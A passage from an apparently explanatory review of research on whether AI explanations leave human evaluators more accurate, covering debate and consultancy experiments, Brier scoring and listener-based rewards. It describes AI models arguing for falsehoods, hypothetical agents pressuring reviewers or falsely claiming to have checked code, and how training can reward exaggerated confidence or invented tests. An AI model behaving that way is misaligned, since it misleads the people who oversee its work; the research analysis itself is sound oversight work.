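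The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review for governments of research on advanced AI, describes a similar distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. It calls the distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### What each view says about the same cases

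The following table compares a test of accuracy, a test of methods, and Fallis and Lewis's definition of deception. The accuracy column applies only to the single review described in each row.

| Case | Accuracy test | Methods test | Both required | Deceptive, for Fallis and Lewis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, gain: an accurate test report exposes an unsafe change | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
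| Honest, loss: a careful search misses a dependency | Fail | Pass | Fail | Only if such errors systematically benefit the agent |
| Manipulative, gain: pressure leads the evaluator to approve a safe change | Pass | Fail | Fail | No |
| Dishonest, loss: the agent falsely claims to have checked an unsafe change | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes, if the agent benefits in a way that reinforces the claim |

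The views disagree only about the two middle cases. An agent could also gain dishonestly by exaggerating its evidence to an evaluator who discounts everything it says, so it would get the same results as the agent that used pressure.

Judging influence by accuracy has the advantage that nobody has to define or recognize manipulation. If an agent invents a technique that nobody has listed, or chooses facts that give a false impression, the damage can still appear in the evaluator's credences. Accuracy is also closer to what the company wants from a review, which is a correct decision about the code. But the researcher must know the true answers to measure accuracy, so the test is of little use for disputed political questions or outcomes that won't be known for years.

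Judging an AI by its methods lets a researcher object to a threat or a fabricated test result without waiting to learn whether the change was safe, and an honest agent doesn't fail because of bad luck. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* adds that developers can observe a model's methods before they release it. It also suggests that those methods might give early warning of the model's effects on people, but its own results give this little support.

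Requiring both tests is useful because each can detect some problems that the other misses. Pressure toward a true conclusion fails the methods test, and a misleading selection of true facts can fail the accuracy test. To avoid punishing honest agents for bad luck, the researcher should examine the methods in each message but average the accuracy gain over many reviews. The search that missed one dependency would then pass if such searches usually helped. An honest agent would still fail if the evaluator ignored its warnings, so the researcher should find out why an average is negative before blaming the agent.

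This combination will also reject some influence that seems justified. Suppose an agent exaggerates a danger to stop an evaluator from deleting records the company can't replace. El-Sayed and colleagues allow that the benefit can outweigh the manipulation. A researcher who agrees could count bad methods heavily against the influence without automatically rejecting it.

The European Union's AI Act combines methods and results differently. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Requiring both a manipulative method and actual or likely harm is reasonable for a law that imposes penalties. A developer choosing which human ratings to learn from can be stricter, because discarding a doubtful rating does much less harm than wrongly punishing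 a company.

An agent can pass both tests and still tell the evaluator much less than it could have, as happened with the agent that chose its tests the way the prosecutor chose his investigation. The company can deal with this by specifying which tests the agent must run, so that the agent no longer decides how much the evaluator learns.

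## What experiments have measured

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two copies of an AI model argued over them (debate), and less accurately after one copy argued alone (consultancy). The evaluators' average Brier loss fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy.

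The evaluators were Americans recruited online. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptics, who thought, for example, that vaccines or masks don't work. In each session, an evaluator judged one claim from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. She said whether it was true and gave her confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of argument from OpenAI's GPT-4o, she answered again. In the consultancies, the researchers picked the model's side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

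### What the Brier scores add

Researchers calculate Brier scores for yes-or-no questions in two ways. One squares the difference between a person's credence and the truth, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The other adds the squared errors for "true" and "false", which doubles every score. The COVID-19 scores only make sense on the first scale, because the evaluators' starting loss of 0.27 is too low for the second. Their first answers were right about 62% of the time. In the best possible case, they would have known a quarter of the answers for certain and guessed the rest, for a loss of about 0.19 on the first scale and 0.38 on the second.

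The evaluators initially scored slightly worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. They scored slightly better than that person after a debate and much worse after a consultancy.

The percentage of right answers gives a milder picture. It rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell only from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. To see where the rest of the consultancy loss came from, compare each group with a person who is right equally often and always states that frequency as her confidence:

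| | Right answers | Brier loss | Loss of the comparison person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

The last column is calibration error minus resolution. Consultancy raised the Brier loss by 0.069. Fewer right answers account for only 0.003 of that, and the other 0.066 came from confidence that matched the correctness of the answers less well. Even after a debate, the evaluators would have scored better by stating 70% confidence in every answer.

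Rahman and colleagues also reported a measure that works like the linear rule, counting confidence as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Averaged over all sessions, debate moved people about 15 points toward the truth by this measure, and consultancy moved them about 3 points away from it. The harm from consultancy is then a fifth as large as the benefit from debate, whereas by the Brier score it is 1.7 times as large.

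Both measures depend on what evaluators meant by their confidence. Some chose an answer and then gave it a confidence below 40. If a confidence of 20 in "true" is a probability, the evaluator thought the claim was probably false, which is odd after choosing "true". The evaluator may have meant that they were nearly guessing, so that 0 stands for 50% and 20 for 60%.

The choice between these readings can change whether an AI appears to have made its evaluator more accurate. Suppose an evaluator is right about six claims in ten, and an AI raises her stated confidence from 20 to 80 on all ten. If the numbers are probabilities, her Brier loss falls from 0.40 to 0.28. If 0 means 50%, her loss rises from 0.24 to 0.33. Rahman and colleagues used the first reading. The overconfidence they found among people who stated more than 80 would count against consultancy on either reading, but the losses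 would change. Asking evaluators "how likely is it that this claim is true?" would avoid this ambiguity.

### How often the consultant was right

The researchers also didn't assign people to debate and consultancy at random, which weakens the comparison between the two. All 68 evaluators did consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy was similar at the start of both sets of sessions, but the people in the debates had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments.

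The decision to make the consultant wrong half the time had a bigger influence on the result. In the published breakdown, right answers rose from 61.9% to 83.9% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 60.9% to 37.4% when it argued for a falsehood. If evaluators always responded this way, a consultant that argued for the truth 52% of the time would leave their accuracy unchanged, and one that did so 70% of the time would match debate.

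As with Sudhir and colleagues' OpenTrust, the accuracy gain depends mostly on how often the AI argues for the truth, and here the researchers set that frequency themselves. The result gives good reason to be cautious about an AI whose honesty is unknown, but it doesn't predict how accurate people will be after talking to a particular AI that is usually right.

### Earlier debate experiments

Researchers had already found that debate can help when the debaters know something the evaluator doesn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the evaluators had not read. Evaluators chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Michael and colleagues paid the evaluators by a strictly proper scoring rule, which Wen and colleagues did not.

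Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with AI models. Human evaluators reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who heard no arguments. But without the debaters, who could quote from the story, these evaluators had little information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work and report that when debaters have no such private information, debate doesn't consistently beat asking the evaluator directly.

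### Debate on unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments without a hidden text. They recruited 507 people for five set-ups and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten areas of science and technology. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then answered again.

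The share of right answers rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after a debate, with a p-value of 0.028. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

This group happened to start well below 50%, which makes its improvement harder to interpret. If some participants had learned nothing from the debate and switched answers at random, more of them would have switched to the right answer than away from it, because 59% started out wrong. If half of all participants had switched this way, accuracy would have risen to 50%. The final 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%. It is about nine points above the final figure for consultancy, but that difference has a standard error of nearly eight points.

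Another of the five groups gives better evidence for debate, although Carro and colleagues emphasize it less. These participants read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question with one another. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, and the discussion didn't raise it further (62.2%). Random switching can't explain the increase, because it would have slightly lowered the accuracy of a group that started at 52%. However, the increase was not significant after a correction for the number of tests in the study (p = 0.118).

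Carro and colleagues collected confidence but reported their main results as percentages of right answers. Their other analyses suggest how a scoring rule might have changed the results. Among participants who read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of answers were right, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85. Confidence therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones, which would improve the resolution part of a Brier score. But if participants meant the number as a probability, those who stated at least 85 and were right 75% of the time were overconfident, which would worsen the score. For consultancy, Carro and colleagues report that confidence rose without any improvement in accuracy, which would probably have produced a negative Brier gain, much as in the COVID-19 study.

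The true answers are less certain here than in the COVID-19 study. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources and wrote the false ones themselves, but no expert in the ten fields checked the statements.

When other AI models replaced the human evaluators, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a further test, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a correct or an incorrect general belief about the topic. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 52.3% to 50.8%, but it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the starting belief was correct and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was incorrect. The average change can therefore be near zero even when debate makes evaluators more committed to their starting views.

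### Did the benefit transfer to related questions?

One group in the same study answered a question that the debaters had not discussed. A participant might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a passenger flight or a test flight. Researchers rarely score claims that the AI didn't argue about. The experiments on COVID-19 claims and the quiz experiments described below scored only the claim under discussion. They would not detect an AI that was persuasive about one claim but left people wrong about related ones.

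In this group, 50.6% of answers were right before the debate and 58.4% (52 of 89) were right after it. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit of debate transfers to related topics, but they also report a p-value of 1.0 for the comparison with guessing. Without the correction for multiple tests, the p-value would be about 0.14, and neither value proves there was no transfer. The 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so the true accuracy could be no better than guessing or much better.

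Carro and colleagues base their conclusion on the two debate groups' similar final results, 57.6% and 58.4%. However, the confidence interval for the difference extends about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other. If debate had helped only with the question under discussion, the second group should have ended near 50%, about eight points lower than the first, and the interval easily includes that difference. The second group's first and second questions were also different, so nobody's belief about a single claim was measured twice.

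Even clear evidence of transfer would have had limited significance. Each debater had to argue in line with a general position, such as "humans have developed supersonic aircraft", and the related question depended on the same position, so a participant who accepted it could work out the second answer. The reconciliation job in the rounding example is a harder case, because nothing in the agent's explanation would have led the evaluator to think of it.

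### When the AI argues for the truth or against it

Researchers can test whether truth helps an AI persuade people by randomly assigning it true and false answers to argue for. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did this with a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts of events. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for success.

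People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Their accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the truth and fell to 55.1% when it argued for falsehoods. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. In a second study with somewhat different questions, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for the truth and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for falsehoods.

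From these figures one can calculate how often each persuader would have to argue for the truth before listening to it did more good than harm:

| Persuader | Change when arguing for truth | Change when arguing for falsehood | Break-even share of truthful arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 | 50% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 consultancy | +22.0 | −23.5 | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 | 55% |
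| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 | −17.5 | 68% |

The changes are in percentage points. The GPT-4o row compares people with their own earlier answers, and the other rows compare people who had a persuader with people who did not.

Falsehood appears to have a larger effect than truth in three of the four rows, partly because most people already knew the answers. In every hundred answers, Claude had only 30 wrong ones it could correct but 70 right ones it could spoil. It corrected a net 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled a net 22% of the right ones. Someone who cares about an individual belief may therefore think truth has the advantage, while someone who cares about total accuracy may worry more about the falsehoods.

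Liu and colleagues also asked for confidence on every question, but they measured accuracy as the percentage of right answers. This is the threshold rule with a threshold of one half. If an AI lowered someone's credence in the right answer from 0.95 to 0.55, the percentage would not change, but her Brier loss would rise by 0.20. A score that uses probabilities is especially needed for the forecasting questions.

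Another experiment measured how far beliefs moved rather than which answer people chose. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The model argued for or against the theory. A version without safety restrictions increased belief as effectively as it decreased it, and the standard version had very similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

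Equal shifts in belief can change accuracy by different amounts. If a person has a credence of 0.5 in a false theory, lowering it to 0.35 reduces her Brier loss by 0.13, but raising it to 0.65 increases the loss by 0.17. So if an AI promotes a false theory to half of its listeners and debunks it for the other half, shifting everyone's credence by the same amount, the average credence stays the same but the average Brier loss rises.

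### How the choice of questions affects the gain

An AI can seem harmful or helpful depending on whether researchers ask people about things they are unsure or sure of. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. In one question, participants had to say whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI. On the last of the five, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer.

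The published averages allow a rough estimate of the Brier loss on that last question. The estimate below assumes that everyone had her group's average confidence, and it treats a confidence of 0 as a credence of 50%, as Jones and colleagues do when they calculate how often people would switch by chance.

| Last question | Right answers | Average confidence | Estimated Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
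| Experiment 1: the participant was unsure | 51% → 47% | 21 → 76 | 0.26 → 0.42 |
| Experiment 3: the participant was sure and right | 100% → 71% | 95 → 81 | 0.00 → 0.24 |
| Experiment 4: the participant was sure, but wrong half the time | 50% → 61% | 90 → 78 | 0.45 → 0.32 |

In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 was the advisor and argued for the truth about half the time. Participants went from knowing they were unsure to being confident but still wrong about half the time, which raised the estimated Brier loss by about 0.16. The percentage of right answers hardly changed, so that measure alone would again have missed nearly all of the harm.

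The positive gain in the fourth experiment comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked confident mistakes for half the participants, so anything that shook people's confidence would have helped. An advisor who gave no information but convinced all participants that their own answers were guesses would have lowered the estimated loss to 0.25, which is better than the real advisors did. The averages for this experiment combine participants advised by GPT-5 with those advised by another person. The averages for the third experiment also include people who saw only a one-line hint.

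### When truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments to examine when it is easier to persuade people of a truth than of a falsehood. They used 677 conversations in which the AI advisor disagreed with the participant and its record so far could not show whether it was right. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

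Truth's advantage depended on how sure people were at the start. It was an estimated one percentage point or so at an initial confidence of 50, and about 17 points at 90. Most of this difference came from people whose first answer was right. The AI's estimated chance of talking them out of it was 82% when their confidence was 50 and 60% when it was 90. People whose first answer was wrong were almost as easy to persuade at 90 as at 50.

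Confident people may know more, which would help them spot a bad argument. If so, this result is discouraging for reviewers of AI work, because they most need the AI's explanation when they know least, and that is when a true explanation seems to have almost no advantage over a false one. But most of the evidence comes from students answering short questions. These participants could rely only on the conversation and what they already knew, while a code reviewer can also run tests and search for other uses of a function.

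Part of the overall advantage may also come from AI models conceding when they had to argue for falsehoods. They did so in 8.0% of those conversations, compared with one of the 1,467 conversations in which they argued for the truth. Excluding the concessions reduced the overall advantage to just below statistical significance, although the effect of confidence became slightly stronger. GPT-5, the newer of the two models, never conceded in 702 conversations, so researchers can't count on this behavior to protect people.

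Experience with a bad advisor protected people only if they learned the right answers. In the third experiment, some participants were told the right answer after each question. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row then persuaded 21% of them to give up a correct, confident answer, compared with 67% for an AI that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, and the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues reported a compatible result, in which quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it became harder for Claude to persuade afterwards. They seem to have noticed its unreliability because they already knew the answer.

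### Accurate statements and accurate beliefs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion discussed here. The researchers studied conversations about political issues between AI models and 76,977 people. They checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made, but not whether the participants' beliefs became more accurate, which is a separate question. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

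This is a good reason to worry about rewarding persuasion, but the study did not measure whether participants became more accurate. They reported their political attitudes, which have no true answers to score, and a false claim in a conversation does not show that the listener believed it. Measuring an accuracy gain would have required asking participants about the facts behind the issue, such as what a policy costs.

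The experiments by Jones and colleagues show that false statements can accompany an improvement in belief. Human advisors who argued for the right answer made false statements in 35% of their conversations. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Yet these advisors persuaded 65% of their listeners on the last question, about twice as many as those arguing for falsehoods. GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of the conversations in which it argued for the truth. About half of these statements came up in the billiard-ball question, where it repeatedly overstated how high Everest would be on the shrunken Earth. A listener could end up with the right answer about the ball and a wrong belief about the mountain, so whether she became more accurate overall would depend on which questions are in the scored set.

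True statements can also leave people with less accurate beliefs, as when the agent's honest search missed the reconciliation job. This was rare in the quiz conversations. Only 1.4% of them, counting both human and AI advisors, contained a misleading statement but no false one. When the AI argued for a falsehood, 94% of its conversations contained a false statement, so a fact-checker would have caught most of the deception. But the researchers had explicitly allowed the models to lie, and an AI that expected someone to check its statements might mislead with true ones instead. Misleading statements are also harder to identify. The human raters agreed with one another less about them than about anything else they looked for.

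### How long the change lasts

In the debate and quiz experiments, people gave their final answers immediately after the conversation or the group discussion that followed it, so the experiments don't show whether people still held the same beliefs a week later. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), however, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory for at least two months.

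Delaying the measurement could turn an accuracy gain into a loss if some changes in credence fade faster than others. Suppose an AI raises a person's credence in a true claim from 0.6 to 0.9 and her credence in a false claim from 0.4 to 0.5. Her total Brier gain is +0.06. A week later, she has forgotten most of the argument for the true claim, and her credence in it has fallen to 0.65. Her credence in the false claim is still 0.5 because it fitted what she already thought. Her total gain is now −0.05.

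When to measure a person's beliefs depends on what she will use them for. A reviewer who approves or rejects a code change within minutes of reading the agent's explanation acts on what she believes then, so an immediate score is relevant to that decision. Her opinion of the agent's reliability will also affect many later reviews. To measure that effect, researchers would have to test her again after some weeks of working with the agent, preferably on changes where its explanation was wrong.

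## Rewarding an AI for the evaluator's accuracy

Researchers can also train an AI using a measure of how accurate a reader is after seeing its message. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) built a complete system of this kind in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They wanted a language model to write paragraphs with reliable statements of confidence, such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". A paragraph makes many claims and expresses confidence partly in words, so it contains no single number to score, and they scored the reader's forecasts instead. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions.

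Each round of training has four steps:

1. The researchers take a question and its answer from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Another model turns the question into an open request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. The model in training writes the paragraph.
3. A reader sees the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
4. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

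The model's reward is the reader's logarithmic loss with its sign reversed. The reward is −0.51 if the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, and −3.00 if the reader gives it a probability of 0.05.

Band and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and first had to teach it to express confidence. They sampled many paragraphs for each request and had a stronger model summarize them, using the frequency of each claim as the confidence in it. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary would include both percentages. They then trained Llama on the summaries before they began rewarding it.

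Human readers would have been too slow and expensive for training, so a large language model served as the reader at first, and the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and the other gives each a probability. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so a reader could improve its logarithmic score by inflating them all. To prevent this, the researchers subtract from the score $\lambda$ times the difference between the probabilities' sum and 1. If an answer's true probability is $p$, raising the reader's probability from $p$ to $p+\delta$, for a small $\delta$, raises the expected logarithm by about $p\times\delta/p=\delta$. It also increases the penalty by $\lambda\delta$, so inflation lowers the expected score if $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

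A model could also learn to exploit weaknesses in the imitation reader, for example by using wording that the reader misinterprets in the model's favor. Band and colleagues therefore penalized the model for drifting too far from how it wrote before the rewards began.

Readers of the linguistically calibrated model were at least about as accurate as readers of a version of Llama rewarded for including the right answer, and their confidence matched their accuracy much better. This held for human and simulated readers on TriviaQA, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Calibration was also comparable to that of several methods based on GPT-4, which was far more factual, so a less factual model can still give readers a good sense of how far to trust it.

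The researchers did not measure what readers believed beforehand, and they told readers to ignore their own knowledge of the answers. The experiment therefore shows how well the paragraphs convey confidence, but not how much more accurate they would make someone who already has an opinion.

### Other rewards based on a listener

Other researchers have rewarded models for simpler effects on a listener. In *LACIE* (2024), a simulated listener accepts or rejects a model's answers, and training favors right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. In a test with people, they accepted 47% fewer wrong trivia answers from the trained model and no fewer right ones. *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) changes which documents a system retrieves, rather than how it writes, to make users' decisions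 better calibrated.

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a reward that looks like an accuracy score but isn't proper. A model explains which of two images people will prefer, and a second, unchanging model reads the explanation without the final answer. Part of the reward is half of

$$\max(0,\ p-0.5),$$

where $p$ is the listener's probability for the right image. The reward is zero at 0.5 and also at 0.01, so an explanation that makes the listener nearly certain of the wrong image costs no more than one that leaves it undecided. Above 0.5 the reward has the linear rule's fault of favoring certainty. The method did improve the model's own accuracy, which was its purpose, but it would be a bad way to train an AI to inform people.

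A separate group of methods scores the confidence that a model states in its own answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts a scoring-rule loss for its stated confidence. The choice of rule matters here, even among strictly proper ones. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states this honestly, its expected reward with the Brier rule is

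$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model should give its most probable answer. With the logarithmic rule, the expected reward is $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is −0.19 for an answer that is 50% likely to be right. The model could instead earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports a proof that one class of proper rules avoids this problem.

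Expressing confidence accurately in ordinary language remains difficult. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which rewrites a model's answers after they are generated to make their wording match their reliability, calls the problem "largely unsolved".

### Five proper rules as rewards

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with each of five strictly proper scoring rules. They rewarded the model for the accuracy of its own forecasts, not for that of anyone who read them. The study therefore shows how different rules work as rewards, but not how they would affect an AI that has to inform an evaluator.

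The model forecast news events 7 to 90 days ahead, such as whether a tariff would end by a certain date. The researchers trained it on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965. Besides the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules, they used two rules defined by the weight each gives to different decision thresholds. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds near one half.

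| Training reward | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Calibration error here averages the differences without squaring them. The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Before rounding, the Brier-trained model had the lowest Brier loss.

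All five rules have the same ideal forecast, but training never reaches it. The model makes eight attempts at each question and learns from how each attempt's score compares with the average. If an event happens, the gap in reward between forecasts of 0.10 and 0.02 is about nine times the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 under the logarithmic rule, but less than twice as large under the Brier rule. Logarithmic training therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, which may be why that model was the best calibrated.

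Turtel and colleagues estimated where the improvements came from. The Brier-trained model gained most from using relevant information, while the logarithmic one gained more than the others from reducing random variation in its forecasts. This difference held when they repeated the training for these two rules with three random starting points, but the small differences in overall accuracy depended on the starting point. They trained the other three versions only once. Average response length ranged from about 360 to 2,700 tokens (pieces of words), so the models did different amounts of reasoning. The evidence that a proper reward helps is much stronger than the evidence that any one rule is best.

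### A proper reward can favor an exaggerated message

When a strictly proper scoring rule is applied to an AI's own forecast, the AI maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual credence. If the reward depends on the evaluator's credence instead, the AI's expected reward is highest when her credence matches its own, but this doesn't give the AI a reason to tell her the truth.

Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 0.5 that a code change is safe. She reads the AI's stated probability and adopts the average of that number and her own. The AI believes that the change is safe with probability 0.7. If it says 0.7, she ends at 0.6, and the AI expects her Brier loss to be 0.22. If it says 0.9, she ends at 0.7, and the AI expects her loss to be 0.21. Under any strictly proper rule, the AI expects her loss to be lowest when she ends at 0.7, so every such rule rewards the exaggeration.

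More generally, if her starting credence is $a$, the AI's belief is $b$ and she gives the AI's statement a weight of $w$, the statement with the highest expected reward is

$$a+\frac{b-a}{w}.$$

If the evaluator gives the AI's report a weight of one quarter, the AI would need to report a probability of 1.3, which is impossible. The best it can do is claim certainty, which brings her only to 0.625. If she overreacts to its reports, it does better by understating its confidence. These distortions don't require a plan to deceive, because training will make messages with inflated numbers more common if they earn more reward. The same applies to inflated evidence, such as a claim to have run a test that the AI never ran.

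The evaluator ends up with the right credence but is wrong about what the AI believes, which can hurt other people. If she forwards the message to a colleague who takes it at face value, his credence will end at 0.9. His expected Brier loss is then 0.25, the same as if he had stayed at 0.5.

Band and colleagues' readers were told to ignore what they knew, so they could take the stated probabilities more or less as written, and an honest number earned the highest reward. But a real evaluator who averages that number with her own opinion will still end at 0.6. Instead of letting the AI compensate for her caution, the company could tell her how reliable the AI's numbers have been, so that she learns to rely on them more.

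Another solution is to score the AI's stated probability directly, alongside the evaluator's credence. This reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. If the two Brier losses count equally, the AI in the example minimizes

$$(s-0.7)^2+\left(\frac{0.5+s}{2}-0.7\right)^2$$

by stating $s=0.74$. Lovén (2026), in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, makes the general point that a guarantee of honest reporting applies when the AI maximizes its expected score, and that adding other incentives can break it. To restore the guarantee, developers could reward only the AI's own report and leave the evaluator's accuracy as a measurement. They needn't restrict this to numbers, since Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, construct proper scores for written text. But they would then lose the incentive to explain things in a way that the evaluator understands.

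Researchers could also check for exaggeration by privately asking the AI for its probability and comparing the answer with what it told the evaluator. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that asking for a probability is a reasonable way to measure a capable model's belief. The researchers inferred beliefs from many different responses, and for the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set. But a model that has learned to exaggerate to evaluators might give the same inflated number in private.

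### Where the true answers come from

Every reward discussed so far requires someone to know the right answer eventually. There are four common sources, each with different weaknesses.

Band and colleagues used questions with known answers. Such questions are easy to obtain and allow an immediate reward, but a company most needs help with questions that nobody has answered. Training on easy questions may carry over to hard ones, and the improvement did extend to unfamiliar subjects, but they could only test this on other questions with known answers.

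Turtel and colleagues scored a model's forecasts against later outcomes. They gave the model only the news available before a certain date, and a separate system used later news to determine what had happened, without seeing the forecast. This works for questions that nobody could answer at the time. But they had to drop questions without a clear outcome, and in a code review, a change that the company rejects may never have a clear outcome.

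Experts can judge cases that have no clear outcome, as they did for the COVID-19 claims in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. But they are expensive and sometimes wrong, especially about work that is also too difficult for the evaluator.

The last option is to use other evaluators' opinions. Kong and Schoenebeck explain why simply rewarding agreement is risky. If people have to name the US state closest to Africa, most will guess Florida. An expert who knows that it is Maine may still say Florida to match the others. In one of their examples, graders judge an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time and its writing style correctly 90% of the time. Two graders working independently will agree 58% of the time on quality but 82% of the time on style. A reward for agreement therefore favors grading style over quality. Code reviewers might likewise agree more about whether a change looks tidy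 than about whether it is safe.

### Correcting for wrong labels

If the people who supply the answers make mistakes at a known rate, a researcher can correct for the mistakes. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes a way to do this that also works for accuracy gains.

Suppose an explanation has a gain of $T$ if the proposition is true and $F$ if it is false. Labelers call a true proposition false with probability $e_1$, and a false one true with probability $e_0$. The researcher needs two corrected gains, $C_T$ for the label "true" and $C_F$ for the label "false", that are right on average whatever the truth is:

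$$(1-e_1)\,C_T+e_1\,C_F=T,$$
$$e_0\,C_T+(1-e_0)\,C_F=F.$$

Solving these gives

$$C_T=\frac{(1-e_0)\,T-e_1F}{1-e_1-e_0},\qquad C_F=\frac{(1-e_1)\,F-e_0T}{1-e_1-e_0}.$$

In the rounding example, the agent's explanation raised the evaluator's credence in "safe to deploy" from 0.6 to 0.8. The Brier gain is 0.12 if the change is safe and −0.28 if it is unsafe. Suppose labelers call 10% of safe changes unsafe and 30% of unsafe changes safe.

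| | Uncorrected gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Label "safe" | +0.12 | +0.187 |
| Label "unsafe" | −0.28 | −0.480 |
| Average for a safe change | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Average for an unsafe change | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Without the correction, the agent's average penalty for misleading her about an unsafe change is little more than half what it should be. The correction makes both averages exactly right. It also preserves strict propriety, since the corrected score is on average the same as the score the true answers would give.

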